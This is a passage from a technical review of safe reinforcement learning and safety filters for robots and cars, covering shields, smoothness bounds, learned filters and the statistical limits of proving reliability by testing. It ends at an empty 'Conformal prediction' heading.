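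They tested 21 configurations in five small simulated environments, repeating each 100 times. In most environments, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities. Shielding helped most where taking risks earns more reward. In one such environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in. The final policies of unshielded agents were unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, compared with 4.5% for the shield with true probabilities and about 4% for the adaptive shield. However, the adaptive shield earned less reward than the shield with true probabilities (8.3 versus 19.9).

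In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's target was 5%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds an imperfect route early and collects most of its data there. The intervals along this route become narrow, so it looks safer than alternatives that the agent has hardly tried, and the shield keeps the agent on it even if an alternative is actually safer. Safety also depends on how far the shield looks ahead. In an environment with a safe road and a more rewarding risky one, each 100 steps long, agents whose shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer took the risky road and ended up unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. With a lookahead of 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe.

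The default method has no proof of safety. It narrows its intervals faster than Hoeffding's inequality justifies, and on 5% of steps the agent takes a random action that the shield doesn't check. When the researchers limited these random actions to ones the shield allowed, agents in two environments failed to find better routes. The experiments are therefore evidence of safety without a formal guarantee, even though the shield itself is computed formally.

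### Continuous systems and smoothness

Counting works only if the same states keep coming up. A real car's speed varies continuously, so the engineer has to infer how it brakes at 12.5 m/s from measurements at other speeds. This requires assuming a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how quickly deceleration changes with speed. Suppose full braking achieves 8 m/s² at both 10 and 15 m/s. If the deceleration changes by at most 0.2 m/s² per m/s of speed, it is at least 7.5 m/s² at 12.5 m/s. If the limit is five times as large, the deceleration there could be as low as 5.5 m/s².

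Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use a more flexible assumption. They model the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ for every state and action. The uncertainty is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them. If f is the true function, the safety proof needs the following to hold for every state and action and after any number n of measurements, with probability at least 1 − δ:

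|f(s, u) − μₙ(s, u)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(s, u)

βₙ = B + 4ν √( γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ) )

Here ν describes the size of the measurement noise, and γₙ describes how much n measurements can reveal about the function. B is an upper limit on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The engineer selects this space of functions by choosing how strongly values at nearby points are related. Roughly, functions with sharp changes have a large norm. The engineer has to supply B, and if it is too small, the true function may lie outside the bounds.

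The algorithm starts with a policy that is safe in a small region and a Lyapunov function. This function is a quantity, such as energy, that falls at every step as the system returns to rest. The algorithm divides the states into small cells and checks whether the function would fall even under the worst dynamics within the bounds, with a margin for states between the checked points. The largest region where this holds is safe under the current policy. The algorithm then considers the points in this region from which the system is sure to stay inside it, and takes a measurement where the uncertainty is greatest. The new data tighten the bounds, which lets the algorithm improve the policy and enlarge the region.

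Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never leaves the true safe region during this process. Besides B, they assume that the dynamics are deterministic, that the sensors measure the full state and that the engineer knows the relevant Lipschitz constants.

In the experiment, the algorithm learned to balance a simulated inverted pendulum, starting from a model with too small a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements the safe region had grown considerably, and the pendulum never fell. But the researchers found the theoretical bounds too conservative and set β to 2, which they say gives high confidence for each state separately but not for all states at once. The theorem doesn't cover that setting, so its guarantee didn't apply to this run.

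### The smoothness bound in practice

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, studied how such shortcuts affect the safety of SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine by trying different settings, each of which must score above a safety threshold. The unknown function is the score of each setting rather than the dynamics, but the confidence bounds have the same form. They report that, to their knowledge, every implementation had set β by rule of thumb, to values such as 2, 3 or 4.

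They ran the algorithm 10,000 times on one artificial function, with different random noise each time:

| Choice of β | Runs with at least one unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| From the theory, with the true norm | 0 |
| From the theory, with too small a norm (2.5) | 1,338 |

The theory allowed a failure probability of 1%, or about 100 runs. The last row is the most troubling for anyone relying on the theorem, because the algorithm followed it exactly and only the value of B was wrong.

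An engineer can't easily find an upper bound on the norm. The norm is well understood in mathematics, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case in which someone has derived a bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. Choosing a very large value doesn't solve the problem, because the algorithm may then find nothing safe to try, and nobody can say what counts as very large. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice if their safety depends on such a bound.

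Fiedler and colleagues propose to base safety on a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the measurement noise. If a setting x scored y, another setting x′ is safe when:

y − E − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ safety threshold

Suppose the score is the gap in metres that a car leaves in front of an obstacle, and the threshold is zero. One brake setting leaves a measured gap of 3 m, and the measurement may be off by up to 0.5 m, so the true gap is at least 2.5 m. If the gap changes by at most 5 m per unit of the setting, every setting within 0.5 units of that one is safe. This is a hard guarantee, and β no longer affects safety, because the Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe setting to try next.

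The new assumption limits how sensitive a machine is to its settings, which makes it easier to discuss with an engineer but not necessarily easier to verify. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. Fiedler and colleagues themselves rule out estimating it on the machine, because the trials needed for the estimate would already have to be safe. Some quantities also change too abruptly for a limit on sensitivity to be useful. For example, braking may change gradually with speed, but it can drop from 8 to 2 m/s² within a metre where ice begins.

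Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm from data instead. They generate 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements and base the limit on the larger norms among them. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the limit was too low for only two, well within the stated guarantee. But the guarantee assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the random functions' norms. They acknowledge that this is a prior belief about the function. The test favoured this assumption because the artificial functions were also random combinations of the same general kind.

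Finite data give only a lower bound on a function's RKHS norm. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) use the fact that this bound rises towards the true norm as the sample points become denser, at a rate that depends on how smooth the function is. They fit a curve to the rise and extrapolate to estimate the norm. The method has a firmer theoretical basis than earlier extrapolations, but the function must be somewhat smoother than a finite norm requires, and it must be possible to sample its values safely and without noise. These conditions are realistic when an engineer wants to approximate a computationally demanding controller that already runs on a computer. The method doesn't help with a car whose braking behaviour is unknown, because the engineer can't collect the samples safely.

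Readers of a guarantee based on a Gaussian process should therefore check which value of B or β it uses and why. If the theorem assumes one value and the machine runs with another, the theorem doesn't apply to the machine.

### Why agreement between neural networks is not a bound

Gaussian processes require a lot of computation on large datasets, so many researchers use an ensemble, a group of neural networks that learn the same dynamics from different initial weights. Disagreement among the networks indicates that the model is uncertain. The spread of their predictions is not a guaranteed error bound, because networks trained on the same data can all make similar errors where that data has gaps. For example, five networks trained on dry-road stops might all predict a deceleration between 7.9 and 8.1 m/s² on a wet road that allows only 6, especially if the car has no sensor for rain.

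Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, built a safety filter from five networks, each of which predicts the next state and an ellipsoid of uncertainty around it. Before allowing an action, the filter looks for a plan that starts as close to that action as possible, keeps all five chains of ellipsoids within the safety limits and ends in a region from which a backup controller can take over. If it finds no such plan, it follows the previous one. Safety then follows by the same induction as for the braking car's filter, provided that the ensemble's predicted ellipsoids contain the real system's path.

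The researchers call this assumption very strong, because the networks are accurate only where data exist. It also assumes the error bound directly. With a Gaussian process, the bound follows from an assumption about the function's smoothness, which could in principle be justified on other grounds.

They tested the filter on four simulated tasks: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, a two-jointed arm and a drone. Using only the ensemble's estimate of its own uncertainty, the filter led to significantly fewer violations in most cases than methods without such a filter, but did not eliminate them. Adding a physical model whose parameters were wrong by 20% reduced violations by roughly another factor of ten. They reached zero only for the pendulum, and nearly zero for the drone.

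The violations may have several causes, since the implementation departs from the theory in other ways. The filter uses states it has already visited to estimate the region where the backup controller works, and this estimate can be too large. When the filter fails to find a plan many times in a row, it turns the safety limits into penalties. Planning failures affected at most 2% of steps in most tasks, but about 39% in the worst case with the arm. An engineer could check how often an ensemble captures new recordings and apply the coverage bounds for conformant models, but the resulting bounds would hold only for recordings of the same kind.

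### Where the first safe data come from

All of these methods need data before they can protect anyone, and an agent without data has to learn about danger by encountering it. In *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022) reduce safety violations during training by acting on a pessimistic estimate of future danger from an uncertain learned model. Some violations still occur, and the researchers suggest starting with a safe policy, based on knowledge of the task, as a future improvement.

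A simulator can supply samples of dangerous actions without risk, and *Robust Shielding* used one to cover every pair of state and action. But confidence intervals computed from those samples apply only to the simulator. If the probability of a skid is 0.001 in the simulator and 0.01 on the road, a billion simulated stops give a very narrow interval around 0.001, which excludes the true value.

Records of earlier operation come from the real system, but they cover only what people chose to do. If drivers always brake early, late braking has no samples, so its probability interval runs from 0 to 1 and the shield blocks it, which is safe but restrictive. If drivers instead brake late only when they can see that the road is dry, and the model omits the state of the road, the records will make late braking look safer than it is. More records of the same kind will narrow the intervals without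 correcting this bias.

The remaining source is a policy already known to be safe. Gronauer and colleagues collected their first 8,000 samples with simple stabilising controllers, which would take less than three minutes at 50 samples a second. Such a controller can perform its task badly as long as it keeps the system within limits. Tokmak and colleagues trained policies in a simulator, then changed the simulated environment to imitate the real world, for instance by adding wind to a lunar lander. They used the old policies as safe starting points for further tuning. They also improved the controller of a real pendulum over 30 trials, starting from a setting that worked, and none of the trials was unsafe.

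How far an agent can get from such a start depends on smoothness. In a finite model without further structure, sampling one action gives no information about neighbouring actions, so the shield can allow only actions that someone has already tried. With a valid limit on the rate of change, measurements inside the safe region also constrain what can happen just outside it, so the region can grow without a violation.

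For the braking car, the crude model with decelerations from 5 to 9 m/s² can provide the first policy, which brakes at 40 m from a speed of 20 m/s. Each stop provides a measurement of the deceleration, and as the range narrows, the filter can take over closer to the obstacle. The car doesn't have to brake late to learn this, because full braking from 40 m reveals the deceleration just as well. A quantity that changes only close to the failure set, such as the airflow around a drone just above the ground, is harder to learn safely. The car's first policy is safe only if the crude model is conformant, so someone still has to justify the 5 m/s² lower bound before the first stop.

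## Learning safe behaviour without a proof

An engineer who can't justify even a crude lower bound on a car's braking can't prove that the car will stop. The usual alternative is to train the system to behave safely and then measure how often it fails. Designers can build safety into the agent's training, or leave the agent unchanged and train a separate filter to check its actions.

### Training under a cost limit

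Constrained training relies on the soft constraint that caps average cost. The agent maximises its expected total reward R while its expected total cost C, for example the number of collisions per episode, stays within a limit B. Many algorithms combine reward and cost in a single score, using a multiplier λ that never falls below zero:

R − λ(C − B)

The algorithm raises λ when the measured average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below the limit. A higher λ gives cost more weight in the score.

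Suppose the limit is 0.01 collisions per drive. A car that brakes late earns a reward of 10 per drive and collides in 3% of drives, while a car that brakes early earns 9 and collides in 0.5%. Late braking has the higher score until the penalty per collision, λ, reaches 40, where the extra 2.5% of collisions cancels the extra reward of 1. The best mix of these behaviours within the limit is to brake late in one drive out of five, chosen at random. This earns an average of 9.2 per drive and reaches the limit exactly, with an average of one catastrophic collision per 100 drives. If behaviour that causes more collisions also earns more reward, a perfect optimiser will cause as many collisions as the limit allows.

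The multiplier also does not account for how the cost is distributed across episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) describe a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Training treats it the same as a policy with a cost of 10 in every episode.

Tetteh and Fleming measured the problem for five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, and the average cost of the ten worst was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average across all episodes, because the multiplier does not guarantee that even the average cost stays under the limit when the policy is a neural network. The one exception was CPO on the easiest task. Its average cost was 19, under the limit of 25, but its ten worst episodes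 averaged 139, and its reward was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms.

Stricter training did not solve this. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stronger constraints, some of which penalised the worst episodes directly. On the navigation task they studied most closely, the reward fell towards zero as they increased the penalties, while the average cost of the worst episodes stayed above about 130. But on two simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst episodes within the limit and kept the reward high. They suggest that stronger constraints work only where the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. That fits their results, although some comparisons rest on one or two training runs.

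### Learning to recognise danger

A learned safety filter uses a neural network to estimate how close each action would bring the system to a failure it can no longer avoid. The value-based filter in the earlier Safety Gymnasium experiment was of this type. With g(s) again as the distance to the nearest hazard, let Q(s, u) be the smallest value that g will ever take if the system does u now and its best to stay safe afterwards:

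Q(s, u) = min{ g(s), max over u′ of Q(s′, u′) }

The braking car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from the obstacle, with 0.1 seconds between decisions. If it brakes now, it stops with 5 m to spare, so Q is 5. If it holds its speed for one more step, it uses up 2 m of that margin, so Q is 3. A filter with a threshold of 4 would block holding speed and switch to the fallback, the action with the highest Q.

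The network can learn Q from records of what the system did and what happened next, without any equations of motion. To make the learning stable, researchers usually blend in the current distance, using a discount factor γ just below 1:

Q(s, u) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over u′ of Q(s′, u′) }

The blend makes distant danger look milder than it is, so designers move γ close to 1 as training proceeds. The data is a larger difficulty, because the estimate matters most near the edge of the safe set, and the network can only be accurate there if the records include near misses and failures.

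### Filters that work from camera images

The braking car's failure set is easy to define, but nobody can write down equations for an open bag of sweets, or list the positions of the sweets that count as a spill. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter for such cases that works from camera images. It relies on a world model with two learned parts. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent, and a second network predicts the next latent from the current one and the robot's action. A classifier learns from labelled images which latents show a failure. The filter learns its safety values from sequences generated by the world model, so the robot doesn't have to cause more failures while the filter trains.

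They first tested this latent safety filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The car is simple enough for a computer to calculate the true safe set, so they could compare the filter's results against it. The filter's F1 score was 0.984, where 1 means it classified every state correctly. A filter that had learned from the car's true position and heading scored 0.987. Working from images therefore lowered the score only slightly here, but the world model had learned from 2,000 random drives that covered the small environment well.

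In the second task, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. Without a filter, the arm toppled a red block in 36% of 50 runs, even though it had been trained with a penalty for doing so. With the latent filter, it toppled one in 20% of runs and completed the task in the rest. Another filter, which estimated the probability of failure, was very sensitive to its threshold. A stricter threshold reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 28% to 22%, but the arm then left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

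In the hardware trial, a robot arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. The world model had learned from 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed spills. To produce a policy that was likely to fail, Nakamura and colleagues trained it on demonstrations in which a person lifted secretly sealed bags by the wrong end. On open bags, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single Skittle. The filter barely affected a well-trained policy.

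The same filter still prevented spills when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The encoder probably recognised the new bags as similar objects, but the world model had no data on how they move. Nakamura and colleagues say that their filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, and that it comes without formal assurance because the world model, the classifier and the safety values may all contain errors.

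### Confident errors in unfamiliar situations

A world model that has no data on a situation still makes a prediction, and the prediction may look normal. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car whose training data contain no drives into one of two forbidden areas. When the model simulates a drive into that area, the imagined car jumps to a safe position elsewhere. A filter trained on such sequences classifies the manoeuvre as safe.

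Their remedy is to treat unfamiliar situations as failures. They train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent and measure how much the predictions differ, using a formula that separates a lack of data from ordinary randomness. If the difference exceeds a threshold, they add the situation to the failure set. The filter then learns to avoid unfamiliar situations in advance, just as it avoids obstacles, and its fallback policy learns to steer back to familiar ones.

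In a second version of the car task, the data consisted of 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones. The plain latent filter classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, and the uncertainty-aware filter 5%. From 181 difficult starting positions, the fallback policy kept the car safe in 63% of cases with the plain filter and in 82% with the uncertainty-aware one. With 500 random drives instead of 50, both filters classified states equally well.

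They also tested the filters on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, over 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Runs that failed | Runs left unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The uncertainty-aware filter halved the failure rate, but it intervened five times as often as the plain filter and left more runs unfinished. When a different policy controlled the arm, the plain filter raised failures from 44% to 51%, while the uncertainty-aware filter reduced them to 15% and left 28% of runs unfinished. Adding a learned filter doesn't always help, because a filter that misjudges safety can replace a harmless action with a dangerous one.

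The effect was largest on a real robot playing Jenga. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with the plain filter, compared with 8% with the uncertainty-aware one. The blocks started in the same arrangement each time, and the researchers say the filter would not work reliably on a very different tower.

Seo and colleagues calibrate the disagreement threshold with a statistical guarantee that the filter will rarely flag a familiar situation as unfamiliar. There is no similar guarantee limiting how often the filter accepts an unfamiliar situation because the networks happen to agree. The researchers also note that the world model can be wrong in familiar situations, and they do not claim that the filter prevents all failures. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that becomes more cautious as the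 world model's observed prediction errors grow.

More caution can't make up for information that the encoder discards. Suppose the encoder discards the shine of a wet road, so that wet and dry roads produce the same latent. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the obstacle, the car can safely hold its speed for another step on the dry road, where it needs 25 m to stop. On the wet road it needs 33.3 m and should already be braking. The filter receives the same latent in both cases, so to keep the car safe on the wet road it must also block the car from holding its speed on the dry one.

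Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, define a measure called the overlap, which engineers can compute from recordings. They group similar latents and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions that are in a cell with at least one unsafe action. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded unsafe actions must refuse at least this share of the safe ones. A trained filter can make finer distinctions within a cell, but no filter can tell apart two situations whose latents are identical.

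One study compared three ways to give a filter safety information in a camera-based navigation task. The first adds a safety classifier to an existing world model, the second trains the world model with safety labels included, and the third trains a separate encoder on safety labels alone. When all three filters were calibrated to miss the same small share of dangers, the one with the separate encoder had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. A separate encoder can recover information that the world model's encoder discards, but not information the camera never recorded, such as brake temperature.

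### A filter for racing drivers

Nakamura's and Seo's filters still predict the next latent before they evaluate an action. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that makes no such prediction, in training or in use. It learns Q directly from driving in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator whose equations the researchers treated as unknown. Because Q takes the proposed action as an input, the filter can evaluate the action without calculating the state it leads to.

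The filter picks the action closest to the driver's own that does not use up the safety margin too quickly. With V(s) for the highest Q available in state s, one possible rule is:

Q(s, u) ≥ 0.9 V(s)

Under this rule, the margin may shrink by at most a tenth per step. At a constant 20 m/s, the car in the braking example loses 2 m of margin per step, so the rule permits that speed only while the margin is at least 20 m. The filter therefore starts slowing the car 45 m from the obstacle, gently at first, whereas a filter that intervenes only at the last moment brakes fully at 25 m. If Q is exact, the margin never falls below zero and the car never leaves the safe set. Oh, Lidard and colleagues write that any guarantee for a learned Q depends on whether the learned function is valid, which they did not try to establish.

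The network receives 133 numbers at each step, including the car's recent speed, tyre slip and distance to the edge of the track. Training took 12.8 million steps over more than three weeks. The researchers drove the simulated car into dangerous situations so that the network would learn from them, which would be hard to justify with a real car.

They then divided 83 people into groups that drove with the new filter, with a last-moment filter based on the same network, or with no help. Drivers with the new filter had almost no failures, and they left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. They also had fewer collisions with the other car, but not significantly fewer. One likely reason is that the training treated the other car as part of the environment. Assuming instead that the opponent tries to cause a crash would have made overtaking impossible, because such an opponent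 can always swerve into the car beside it.

The two filters did not differ significantly in safety. The new one intervened during 30% of the driving time, compared with 20% for the last-moment filter, but its corrections were smaller and drivers felt more in control. The study is good evidence that a learned filter can cope with many different drivers, including inexperienced ones whose mistakes may not have appeared in its training. It provides no evidence about other conditions, since everyone drove the same car on the same circuit in ideal weather, with tyre wear switched off.

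### Guarantees that depend on a learned component

Some researchers prove theorems about model-free methods, but the theorems assume that a learned component is accurate. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a shield that needs neither a model nor a simulator. The shield keeps a running budget for the expected future cost. A network called the backup critic estimates the lowest expected cost that the agent could still achieve after each action. If the agent's plan would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimate.

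In the earlier example, late braking has an expected cost of 0.03, early braking 0.005, and the budget is 0.01. If the agent's policy always chooses late braking, the shield makes it brake early with probability 0.8, which lowers the expected cost to exactly 0.01. Constrained training is meant to reach the same mixture, but it has to adjust a multiplier first, while the shield enforces the mixture from the start.

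The critic's estimates may be wrong. Let Δ be its largest error for any state and action, γ the discount factor for costs and x the starting budget. If x is large enough to cover the critic's estimate of the lowest possible cost, the theorem states that:

expected discounted cost ≤ x + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and a critic that is never wrong by more than 0.01, the last term is 2. That is 200 times the budget of 0.01, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the car. For the term to be at most 0.01, the critic's error must stay within 0.00005 in every state, including states the agent has never visited.

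The proof therefore replaces an assumption about the car with one about a neural network, which may be harder to check. An engineer can measure braking on a test track, but measuring Δ requires knowing the true lowest cost everywhere. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list conditions under which Δ shrinks to zero, such as a table-based learning algorithm with sufficient exploration, which means trying every action in every state many times, including the dangerous ones. The bound is also weakest early in training, when the critic has learned least. Even with a perfect critic, the guarantee would cover only the average cost, which still permits one catastrophe in 100 episodes.

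The theory's performance guarantee is also limited. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield allows the best possible policy, but only for deterministic environments, in which an action always has the same result. The proof doesn't cover a road with occasional patches of ice, where the same action can have different results.

The experiments covered six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three random seeds each. In the two running tasks, the method's cost stayed under the limit throughout training, and in the two tasks where the agent drives in a circle, it did so after a short initial period. In the two tasks where the agent has to reach a goal among hazards, the cost sometimes went over the limit. The only method that was consistently safer in those two tasks earned almost no reward.

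An older method called CRABS aimed for no violations at all during training. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, start from a policy that is safe but achieves almost nothing, with no other data and no known model. Their algorithm learns a model of the dynamics with a range of uncertainty, a better policy and a barrier certificate. The certificate is a function h of the state that must satisfy three conditions:

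- h is at least zero in the starting state.
- h is below zero in every state of the failure set.
- If h is at least zero now, it is still at least zero in every next state that the learned model considers possible under the policy.

By induction, the system never reaches the failure set. A neural network represents h, and Luo and Ma design its formula so that the first two conditions hold automatically. The algorithm trains the network to meet the third condition by repeatedly searching for states that violate it and adjusting the network to fix those violations. The agent explores only inside the certified region, and what it learns there improves the model and enlarges the region.

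Luo and Ma tested CRABS on simulated tasks with two to four state variables, such as balancing a pendulum. It had no violations during training, while earlier methods needed at least 80 unsafe runs on the pendulum and hundreds on some other tasks. Those methods need unsafe runs because they learn what is dangerous by comparing them with safe ones. CRABS can predict danger from its learned model, provided that the true dynamics lie within the model's range of uncertainty. Luo and Ma say in a footnote that they do not offer an end-to-end formal guarantee, because nobody can ensure that the search finds every violation or that a neural network's uncertainty estimate is correct. The shield with the backup critic, by contrast, has a theorem but sometimes went over its limit.

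### Where proofs cannot reach

Grid-based methods can compute the safe set for only about six variables, but the racing filter uses 133 numbers and the latent in the Skittles experiment has 98,304. Engineers also have no conformant model of sweets in a soft bag, so the practical choice there is usually between a learned filter and no filter.

A filter can also prevent failures that careful training of the policy does not. In the block task, Seo and colleagues trained a policy with a penalty for actions whose results the world model could not predict well, but the policy still failed in 63% of runs. Adding their uncertainty-aware filter, built from the same recorded data, cut the failure rate to 26%, although the arm left a third of the runs unfinished. In a harder version, with blocks of varying size, weight and friction, the filter cut the failure rate from 95% to 36%.

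These large reductions may be enough for a robot that handles sweets or wooden blocks, but they would be far from enough for a road car. The best result, on the Jenga tower, was a failure rate of 8% over 50 replays. Even 50 replays without a failure would not show whether a system fails once in 1,000 runs or once in a million.

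## What trials and statistical certificates can establish

If a robot topples its tower in 5% of runs, it has about an 8% chance of completing 50 runs without toppling it, so 50 clean runs don't rule out a 5% failure rate. The same reasoning gives a general limit on what an engineer can conclude from outcomes alone.

Let n independent runs each fail with the same probability p. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, the engineer can reject, with 95% confidence, every value of p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The boundary is where:

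(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Fifty clean runs put the failure probability below about 6%, and 1,000 put it below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million clean runs. Raising the confidence level to 99% increases the 3 only to 4.6, and a single failure among the n runs increases it to 4.7 at 95% confidence.

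The rule needs no equations of motion. It also covers faults that a safety proof can miss, such as a software bug or a slow sensor, as long as they occur as often in the trials as they will in use. But the trials must be independent, and p must stay the same throughout the trials and use.

### Millions of years and millions of miles

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how far a clean record should change an observer's expectations. For someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, they derive the chance of another t hours without failure, after t₀ hours without one:

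t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. The same prior assumptions give a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀ per hour after t₀ failure-free hours, which agrees with the rule of three. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours can claim a median of a million hours to the first failure only by essentially believing the claim before the test begins.

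Aviation needs far more than a million hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about nine hours a day, has about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a similar requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A single unit that just met it would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing, and 10,000 units running together would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. To show that the requirement was met under the rule of three, the 10,000 units would have to run for about 342 years without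 any failures.

The number of trials matters more than the number of hours. Butler and Finelli show that if a system handles one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, it would need only 1.3 years of testing for the same requirement. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can't be shortened this way. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, still highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

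Kalra and Paddock at RAND made the best-known calculation for driverless cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) summarises their result. Americans die on the roads about once per 100 million miles, and a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to prove with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. The rule of three would give 300 million miles for a rate of exactly one death per 100 million. The study used 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3/1.09 is 2.75, so its figure is right for a fleet that has no deaths. Driverless Future gets 291 million by counting fatal crashes instead of deaths. Fatal crashes are the better unit because deaths in the same crash are not independent.

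Measuring the fatality rate takes much longer than bounding it. GlobalSpec reports RAND's figure of 8.8 billion miles for an estimate within 20% of the true rate, again with 95% confidence. This checks out too, because estimating the rate that closely requires observing about 96 deaths (1.96/√96 is 0.2), which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 400 years to cover that distance, and about twelve and a half to cover the 275 million miles needed for the bound.

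Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disagrees. Using an epidemiological analysis of real-world data, he finds that millions of miles are typically enough to validate a strict target for fatal crashes, although Sweden, where such crashes are already rare, would need 1.9 billion. Driving 10 million miles without a death is very weak evidence of safety by itself, because average human drivers would do so about 90% of the time. A method that needs only millions of miles must therefore use other data or stronger assumptions.

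Driverless fleets have since driven distances on the scale RAND described. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. This is strong evidence about serious crashes, which happen often enough to measure. For deaths alone, 220 million miles would fall short of RAND's threshold even if none had occurred. A single city provides even less evidence about rare crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) counted 94% fewer crashes with airbag deployment over 5.4 million miles, a statistically significant difference. But it expected human drivers to have only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the same distance. Drivers with that average would have none about 30% of the time, so the Atlanta miles can't show much about the worst crashes unless their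 rate falls along with that of milder ones.

### What restarts the count

Every trial has to test the same system in the same conditions. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment. Operating systems, for example, are much more reliable at some sites than at others. They knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. If the braking car made its 3,000 clean stops in a dry city, the bound of 0.1% doesn't carry over to a mountain road, or to a city where pedestrians step out more often. If the driver sometimes has to take control, the bound doesn't carry over from trained test drivers to ordinary owners either. This is why reporting separate figures for Atlanta, as Waymo does, is good practice.

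After a repair, the system also needs another long run without failures, unless there is some other reason to trust the change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. Retraining a neural network is a more drastic change than most repairs, because it can alter the policy's behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault. A good record for the training method helps only a little. If ten earlier policies from the same method all met the requirement, and the engineer began with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11/12 probability of meeting it, which leaves about an 8% chance that it falls short.

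Trials made during training are even weaker evidence. The policy changes as the agent learns, so 1,000 clean episodes may amount to one trial each of 1,000 different policies. The episodes also aren't independent, since each policy depends on what happened in earlier episodes. Using test results to choose a policy can bias the estimate too. If 100 candidates each fail in 1% of runs and each gets 300 test runs, any one candidate has about a 5% chance of a clean record, so about five will have one. An engineer who picks one of these five and applies the rule of three will report a failure probability below 1%, and would have reported the same if every candidate had been slightly worse. An engineer can avoid these problems by stopping training, choosing the policy, and only then counting fresh trials.

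### Conformal prediction

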